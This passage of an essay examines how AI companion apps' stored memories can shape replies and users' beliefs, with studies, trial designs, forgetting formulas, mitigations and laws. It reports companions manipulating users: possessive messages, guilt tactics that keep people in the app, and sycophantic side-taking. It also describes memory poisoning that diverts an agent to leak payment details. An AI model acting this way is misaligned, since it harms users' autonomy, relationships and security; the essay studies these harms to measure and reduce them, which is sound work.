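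A user's awareness of the influence isn't enough to make it acceptable either, since a gambler may know the odds well and keep betting. One participant in *The AI Amplifier Effect* recalled her companion telling her that its autonomy was secure because "you cannot truly leave me". She controlled the prompts, but such control may be little help to someone who feels unable to stop.

A third possible safeguard is that the user can reverse the change, which could mean the change in the app or the change in the person. Joan can delete a visible note in seconds, but deleting it won't change her opinion of Beth. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral judgments, and the shifts persisted for 14 days. But lasting changes can be good, and nobody expects a good education to be reversible.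 It seems more useful to ask whether Joan could change her mind again, which would be easier if she had other friends to talk to and could leave the app without much distress.

The remaining question is whether the change serves the user or the target the company measures. Often it serves both, so the test is informative mainly when the two conflict. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes such a conflict, in which tactics increase time in the app by keeping people talking after they intended to leave.

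Serving the user requires more than pleasing her. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) sometimes found it hard to tell whether a companion was giving the right answer or the one they wanted to hear. Sharma and colleagues offer a more definite standard, under which an interaction disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less consistent with those values. A change in behavior alone doesn't count as disempowerment, and neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars after getting GPS.

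By that definition, whether Joan is worse off for phoning Beth less depends on whether Beth really does take her for granted and how much the friendship matters to her. This test deserves the most weight when it is conclusive, because Robin can influence what Joan approves of but can't change whether Beth was forty minutes late. It is often inconclusive, because outsiders may know little about Beth and nobody may be sure of Joan's deeper values.

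### A possessive partner, written by the user

Suppose Joan writes into the backstory that Robin is a jealous boyfriend who wants her to himself. One reason to let her is that people have long enjoyed novels about controlling lovers, and she knows that this one is fictional. Sharma and colleagues also note that adults sometimes enter relationships in which they give up authority, and the researchers don't treat such deference as a problem in itself.

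A companion's story can become a problem when it continues into the user's real life. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a woman whose companion, a user-generated character drawn from a book, told her not to wear a dress to a party. Another woman's companion sent jealous replies when she mentioned her real boyfriend, so she began calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend". When she visited his city, she got notifications on her phone asking where she was and why she was with someone else.

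Joan's line in the backstory shows that she wanted jealousy in the story, but not that she agreed to messages that interrupt a visit to a friend and also bring her back to the app. A sensible boundary would let Robin be jealous within a scene but not discourage Joan from seeing real people. People disagree about whether she should get the messages if she explicitly asks for them too, understands them, and says months later that she still likes them. Someone who puts autonomy first would let her have them, while someone who thinks that possessiveness wears down the judgment of the person approving it would not.

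### A memory of past depression

Suppose Joan told Robin two years ago that she was depressed, and a note of this still goes into the model's input. An old friend would remember it too, and might notice before Joan did that she had stopped sleeping and was canceling plans. Joan may even have asked Robin to watch for those signs. Deleting the note could remove one of the most useful things about a companion with a long memory.

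But if the note is in every prompt, Robin may treat Joan's ordinary bad mood as a symptom and keep bringing up a period she has left behind. She might then start to see herself as more fragile than she is. The information was accurate when she gave it, so correcting errors in the memory store would not solve this.

It seems reasonable to keep the date with the note, use it only when it is relevant, and delete it if Joan asks. It is harder to know what to do if she asks during what looks like a relapse, after earlier telling Robin not to listen to her in that state. This is the same problem as Alice's, but with higher stakes. Joan may have understood her illness better when she gave the earlier instruction, but a language model could easily mistake a recovered person's wish for privacy for a warning sign. It isn't obvious that either instruction should always take priority.

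### An app that encourages someone to see friends

Suppose that Robin slowly steers a lonely user toward other people. It asks about her old friends, suggests meeting one for coffee, and responds warmly when she says how it went. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions encourage relationships with other people, because otherwise time with the app competes directly with time spent with humans. This encouragement may also reduce how much she uses the app, so it is less likely to be a disguised way of raising engagement.

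This case is close to Diana's and raises the same objection. That evening, the user may want only to be left alone with Robin, and she may have good reasons for avoiding certain people. If she chose the encouragement, for instance by making Robin a mentor and saying she wants to go out more, there is little to object to. If the app encourages her secretly because its designers think she should be more sociable, people will disagree about whether the likely benefit justifies it. But if good intentions justify secretly steering her toward friends, they also justify secretly steering Joan away from Beth whenever a designer believes Beth is bad for her. Telling the user avoids this problem and would probably keep most of the benefit.

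### A relationship level that rewards daily use

Replika's levels, which rise as people chat, seem the least objectionable of these cases. Users can see their points, and many apps have similar features. For example, a language-learning app may count the days in a row that someone practices, and people are often grateful for the push. Joan might enjoy reaching level 30 and approve of the system both before and after she reaches it.

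The language learner, though, came to practice, so the count roughly measures what she wanted. Joan came for company or for help with her quarrels, and her level rises with use whether she feels better or worse. This may be harmless if the level is only a badge. But if a higher level or more frequent chatting makes Robin act warmer or happier, the app is making affection depend on use. Joan could understand this arrangement completely and still feel that a day away would let Robin down.

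People who see a companion as entertainment that adults buy would consider a visible reward no worse than a loyalty card. Muldoon and Parke would see it as a way to turn attachment into revenue. This disagreement will probably persist over mild versions of the reward. The reward is much harder to defend when a user wants to take a break but keeps opening the app only because she fears what her absence will do to the character.

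## How the loop can be measured and weakened

A stored note or relationship level matters much less if it never changes how anyone thinks or behaves. To find out whether it does, researchers have to test the record's effect on the app's replies separately from the replies' effect on the user.

### Replaying the same message

An engineer at the company could test the first link by sending Joan's opening message from the tenth evening to the same model with the same system prompt but different memory stores.

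| Comparison | What a difference in the replies would show |
|---|---|
| Joan's notes and an empty store | Having these notes changes the reply |
| Another user's notes and an empty store | Personal notes change the reply even when they describe somebody else |
| Joan's notes and another user's notes | What the notes say about Joan in particular changes the reply |

Replies vary at random, so the engineer has to send the message many times. Suppose Robin takes Joan's side in 30 of 50 replays with her notes and in 15 of 50 with an empty store. The standard error of the difference is

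√(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.3 × 0.7/50) ≈ 0.095,

so the gap of 30 percentage points is about 3.2 standard errors. Repeating the test with saved copies of the store from each evening would also show when the replies began to change.

The replay can't show whether Joan believes what Robin tells her, or whether the notes grew because of Robin or because of Beth. It also raises a privacy problem, since another user's notes may contain things that user has told nobody else. Invented notes or a volunteer's notes would work just as well.

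*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests six models with five memory systems and without memory. Its 1,700 questions, based on long conversations involving 20 people, check for three faults: using personal details that are irrelevant to the question, giving nearly the same answer to different questions, and sycophancy. Scores were 26% to 61% lower with memory than without. One group of questions tests whether a model always takes the user's side in a moral or social dilemma, with lower scores meaning more side-taking. On these, GPT-4o-mini scored 83.4 out of 100 without memory and between 43.4 and 51.0 with it.

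Their measure of repetition would suit a companion app. It converts each reply into a vector, finds the average similarity between all pairs of replies, and subtracts that from 1. If the three pairs among three replies have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. An app that kept bringing up Beth's faults, whatever Joan asked about, would score low.

A model without memory has no personal details to misuse, so it has a built-in advantage on some of the benchmark's questions. The benchmark also uses single, artificial messages, and a language model does much of the scoring. The results are good evidence that memory can distort replies, but they don't show how much memory an app should use.

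### Following people for several weeks

Testing the second link requires a randomized trial of memory like the one proposed earlier. The app could write notes about every user but give the model the notes for only half of them. Each week, researchers would assess the model's replies and the users themselves, including how users feel about people outside the app. Because the app would keep notes on both groups, researchers could also check how accurately the notes describe each user.

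To measure the effect of memory, an experiment needs two groups that differ only in whether the model receives stored notes about the user. In Google DeepMind's five-day experiment, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice on the first day than people in the control group (*d* = −0.35), although the chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions may explain this, because only the personalized versions had been told how to personalize. A better control group would use a chatbot with the same instructions but no stored notes.

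Questionnaires can also miss changes in behavior. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants reported similar levels of self-disclosure with and without memory, but the number of personal details counted in their messages rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without. This result was exploratory, so another trial should test it.

*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, examined the wording on both sides of the conversation. One version of the chatbot kept a memory of measurements from a wearable device and mentioned them in conversation. Its users wrote more about their bodies than users of the other version (*d* = 0.56), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many distress or emotion words they used. The memory seems to have changed what people talked about, but there was no clear sign that it changed how they felt.

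Small effects require very large trials. To have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / *d*² ≈ 21/*d*²

people. For an effect of 0.30, that is about 230. For the 0.014 estimated earlier as the effect of memory on social satisfaction, it is about 107,000. Only a company could easily run a trial of that size. Companies already compare versions of their apps on this scale, so they would mainly need to add questions about users' lives to the usual counts of return visits.

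Another design switches memory on and off for the same person. *MemUse* (2026) describes a four-month study that rotated users at random through several kinds of memory. They averaged 46.8 sessions each, about 6 for each kind. Comparing people with themselves removes the differences between individuals, so this is an efficient way to study the replies.

Alternating sessions with and without memory is a poor way to study slow change in the user, because the effects of one session carry over into the next. It may even suppress the loop being tested for. In the small model of Joan's resentment, with *k* = 0.25 and no extra forgetting, permanent memory makes the resentment grow by 2.4% per session in the long run. If the app keeps writing notes but uses them only every other session, the resentment shrinks by about 4% per session. A researcher using this method would wrongly conclude that the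 version on sale was safe.

Short trials have a similar weakness. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) cites earlier research to support a minimum trial length of four weeks. But in the same example, Joan's resentment doesn't pass its original level until around the thirtieth session, so a four-week trial with daily sessions would end slightly too soon.

Researchers can't ethically give people a companion designed to ruin their friendships. Even an ordinary chatbot can cause problems. In a pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions for every group before the main trial. Afterwards they told each participant which version he or she had used and offered to delete the participant's data. A trial of companion memory would need the same precautions and someone with the authority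 to stop it.

Removing memory during a study can also hurt participants, since a long-standing user may feel that she has lost a partner. Recruiting new users would be kinder, as would storing the app's notes safely and restoring them when the study ends. Excluding vulnerable people protects them, but it leaves out those whom the loop may affect most.

### Changing what the app writes down

Anything that weakens the record can also weaken the sense of continuity that draws people to these apps. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them specifically about memory. One of the eight said she felt more immersed when the character remembered on its own. Another liked that a companion asked whether her latest batch of jasmine had dried. Some *MEM-STRESS* users whose chatbot lacked the wearable data also wished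 it could remember more.

The same interviews suggest that people don't want apps to keep everything forever. One user preferred the app not to retain a passing mood, but said that if it had to, "one week is enough". An expiry date would enforce that limit, and in the small model, extra forgetting can stop resentment from growing.

Lam and colleagues recommend a forgetting formula that gives designers more control than MemoryBank's:

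*w* = *e*^(−(*t*/*η*)^*κ*)

Here *w* is the weight of a memory, *t* is the time since the system last retrieved it, *η* sets how long memories last, and *κ* sets the shape of the decline. The system removes or archives a memory when *w* falls below a chosen threshold. With *η* = 30 days, the weights are:

| Days since last use | *κ* = 1 | *κ* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
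| 60 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

A higher *κ* keeps a memory almost intact for a few weeks and then drops it quickly. But, as in MemoryBank, a note about Beth that Robin uses every evening will never expire. To weaken the loop, it would make more sense to count time from when Joan last raised the subject unprompted. The app would also need different lifetimes for different facts, because forgetting a nut allergy after two months could be dangerous.

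The app could also store what happened separately from what it infers about the person. Participants in Guo and colleagues' study disliked fixed labels. One said her companion treated her as introverted in every situation, although she was sometimes outgoing. For Joan, the app could keep "Beth arrived forty minutes late" for months and let "Joan is sensitive to feeling unappreciated" lapse unless new evidence supported it. It could also record that Robin was the first to use the phrase "taken for granted".

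This also has drawbacks. The longer notes take up space, the software may mislabel who suggested an idea, and a companion that draws no conclusions will be slow to learn how someone likes to be comforted. None of these studies tested whether a model is less likely to side with Joan when its notes include their source.

Lam and colleagues also propose keeping an unaltered log of the original conversations alongside the editable notes and correcting the notes against it at regular intervals. Correcting after every *N* rewrites limits the total error to about *Nε* plus any error the correction leaves behind, where *ε* is the largest error from one rewrite. In the earlier example, with *ε* = 0.02, correcting after every ten rewrites would lower the maximum total error after fifty rewrites from 1 to about 0.2.

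However, an unalterable log of intimate conversations is a serious privacy risk and conflicts with a user's wish to delete them. It also protects only against distortion of the record. If Robin has persuaded Joan that Beth takes her for granted, the log will accurately show Joan saying so.

The same proposal includes a check that rejects new notes contradicting protected facts. The grievance about Beth would probably pass, since a close friend can also take someone for granted. But if "Beth lets Joan down" had become a protected fact, the check might reject the news that they had reconciled. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict checks could slow a system down and stop it from accepting real changes, such as a new address. These proposals, too, are untested.

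### Leaving notes out of the reply

An app can store a note without giving it to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding profiles, or summarizing them differently, when a message calls for correction or disagreement. When Joan asks whether she was wrong, the app could leave out the note that she likes Robin to take her side but keep the note that Beth has a new baby. If it withheld everything, Robin would have to ask who Beth is when Joan wanted to talk to someone who already knew. The app would also have to detect which messages need an honest outside view, and it would sometimes be wrong. A weaker measure is to place the profile further from the newest message, where it had less effect in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests.

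Better search alone won't solve the problem. Hu and colleagues found that memory systems retrieved notes even for questions unrelated to anything the user had discussed. In some of their trick questions, a note was related to the subject but should not have been used in the answer. The models they examined gave retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length.

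Hu and colleagues propose Self-ReCheck, which filters retrieved memories by their relevance to the current message, and say in their introduction that it reduces these faults by 29%. The experiments in the main part of the paper cover five other methods instead, with less encouraging results. The more effective methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20.0% but often reduced performance on a separate test of recall, by as much as 8.5%. Those that preserved recall improved the OP-Bench score by 6.7% at most. Every combination stayed well below the score without memory. These results directly measure the trade-off between restraint and continuity, though only for recalling facts.

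A system could judge a note by whether it changes what happens next, rather than by its subject. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents that carry out tasks. It uses "memory drift" to mean that a planted or misleading memory diverts the agent, not that errors build up through rewriting. In its example, an agent booking a flight retrieves five memories. The one that looks suspicious is harmless, but a routine-looking one causes the agent to send the payment details to an attacker.

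To find which memory is responsible, the researchers rerun the task from the same point with one memory neutralized at a time and check whether the outcome changes. With five memories, this takes five extra runs for each action, which is too slow for a live service. DriftGuard therefore does the reruns in advance and trains a smaller model to predict which memories are dangerous.

A companion company could test Joan's notes in the same way and might find that the line about taking her side accounts for most of the effect. But DriftGuard learns from events that are fairly easy to identify, such as a prevented attack or a task that succeeds after all. A conversation about a quarrel has no such outcome, so someone would have to decide which replies count as bad. Neutralizing one note at a time could also miss the combined effect of a lopsided collection of twenty accurate complaints, none of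 which matters much alone.

### Deciding whether to bring something up

The model doesn't have to use every note it receives. Guo and colleagues used their interviews to write a set of instructions, called Reconsider, that has the model check each memory before replying. One participant had complained that, two days after a low mood, her companion asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke. Another told her companion she wanted something iced, and it reminded her not to have cold drinks.

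Here is how the five checks might apply to the note that Joan feels taken for granted, on an evening when she has made up with Beth and wants ideas for her birthday:

| Check | Question | Joan's note |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is it, and does it still hold? | It is probably out of date |
| Permission | Is this use allowed now? | Joan has set no limit |
| Added value | Would the reply be worse without it? | No |
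| Timing | Is there a reason to use it now? | No |
| Scope | What does the memory actually support? | How Joan felt on one evening |

The model then ignores the memory, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks before using it. Here it should ignore the grievance. If Joan had once said that Beth hates surprises, the model could use that without mentioning it, by not suggesting a surprise party.

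To test Reconsider, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios based on the interviews and had five models answer each one twice, once with the full procedure and once with a few brief rules. Two other AI models then judged the 400 pairs of replies without knowing which method had produced which reply. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred Reconsider minus the percentage in which it preferred the brief rules.

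| Model that replied | Judge: GPT-6 Pro | Judge: Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −6.2 | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +21.2 | +38.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +41.2 | +35.0 |
| All five | +15.3 | +22.8 |

The overall result favors Reconsider, but it is preliminary. No human rated the replies, although the researchers plan to ask experienced companion users to do so. When both judges chose a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time. Some of the benefit may come from the general conversation advice that the long prompt also contains. In a smaller test of two models, Reconsider led a version with that advice but without the memory rules by only 5.6 points with one judge and 7.5 with the other.

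Restraint sometimes made a reply worse. In one scenario, a user who was sleeping badly mentioned "that thing", and the app had notes on two possible causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With the brief rules, Grok named both and asked which one she meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't guess and left her to explain. Both judges preferred the first reply.

The scenarios tested whether using a memory was appropriate, and nobody measured whether Reconsider reduces a companion's influence on its user. Reconsider could make that influence harder to see. If Robin mentions an old complaint about Beth, Joan can object that it no longer applies, but she may not notice if the complaint only makes Robin's advice a little colder. Guo and colleagues say that silent use still requires permission, but all the notes remain in the model's input, so nothing technically prevents the model from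 using a forbidden one.

### Letting the user see, edit and reset

The people Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted different kinds of control. One wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while three others talked about viewing, correcting or deleting what it had stored. Constant requests for permission would soon become tiresome, and a companion that asks whether it may mention a user's depression has to bring up the depression to ask.

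An editable list of notes preserves more continuity than automatic deletion, because the user decides what to lose. It works only if it covers everything the model receives, including any deeper layer of patterns like the one Replika describes. A reset must also be complete, since Tallam's assistant kept about two thirds of its changed behavior when he restored its description but left its memories in place. Even a complete reset would not change Joan's resentment of Beth.

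User control can also strengthen the loop. Joan might delete the notes in which Robin disagreed with her, or read that she is sensitive to feeling unappreciated and start to believe it. Showing her the conversation behind each note would let her question it.

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting departing users take their data with them and giving them technical and emotional support. This matters more now that Character.AI may close. A portable record would let users keep a long history, but it would also carry any distorted notes into the next app.

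### What the law reaches

The laws written for companion apps deal mainly with warnings, crises and children. New York's law includes memory in its definition of an AI companion, but it doesn't regulate what the products remember. An app that dropped its memory between sessions might fall outside the definition. The law requires apps to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to notify users that they are not talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that.

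California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, also requires companies to have a suicide protocol and to disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled. At least every three hours, companies must by default remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill came closer to addressing the loop by restricting unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using an app, but legislators removed that restriction.

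Reminders that a companion is artificial may do little to weaken the loop. Joan has known all along that Robin is software, and in the Reddit posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, knowing this did not prevent guilt, obligation or grief.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, address dependence more directly. The December 2025 draft would have required providers to watch for signs of emotional dependence, remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, make it easy to leave, and let users delete their chat history. One drawback is that an app must infer more about the user's state of mind to watch for dependence.

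Italy's data protection authority intervened against Replika in 2023, and in 2025 it fined the app's developer, Luka, €5 million for lacking a proper legal basis for processing personal data, informing users inadequately and failing to check their ages. European law also gives people the right to see, correct and erase their personal data, which of all these measures applies most directly to the notes an app stores about them. But the right to correct errors is little help when a note is accurate partly because the app influenced the user to match it. Neither of the two American laws requires a company to show users their notes or to test whether those notes are changing them.
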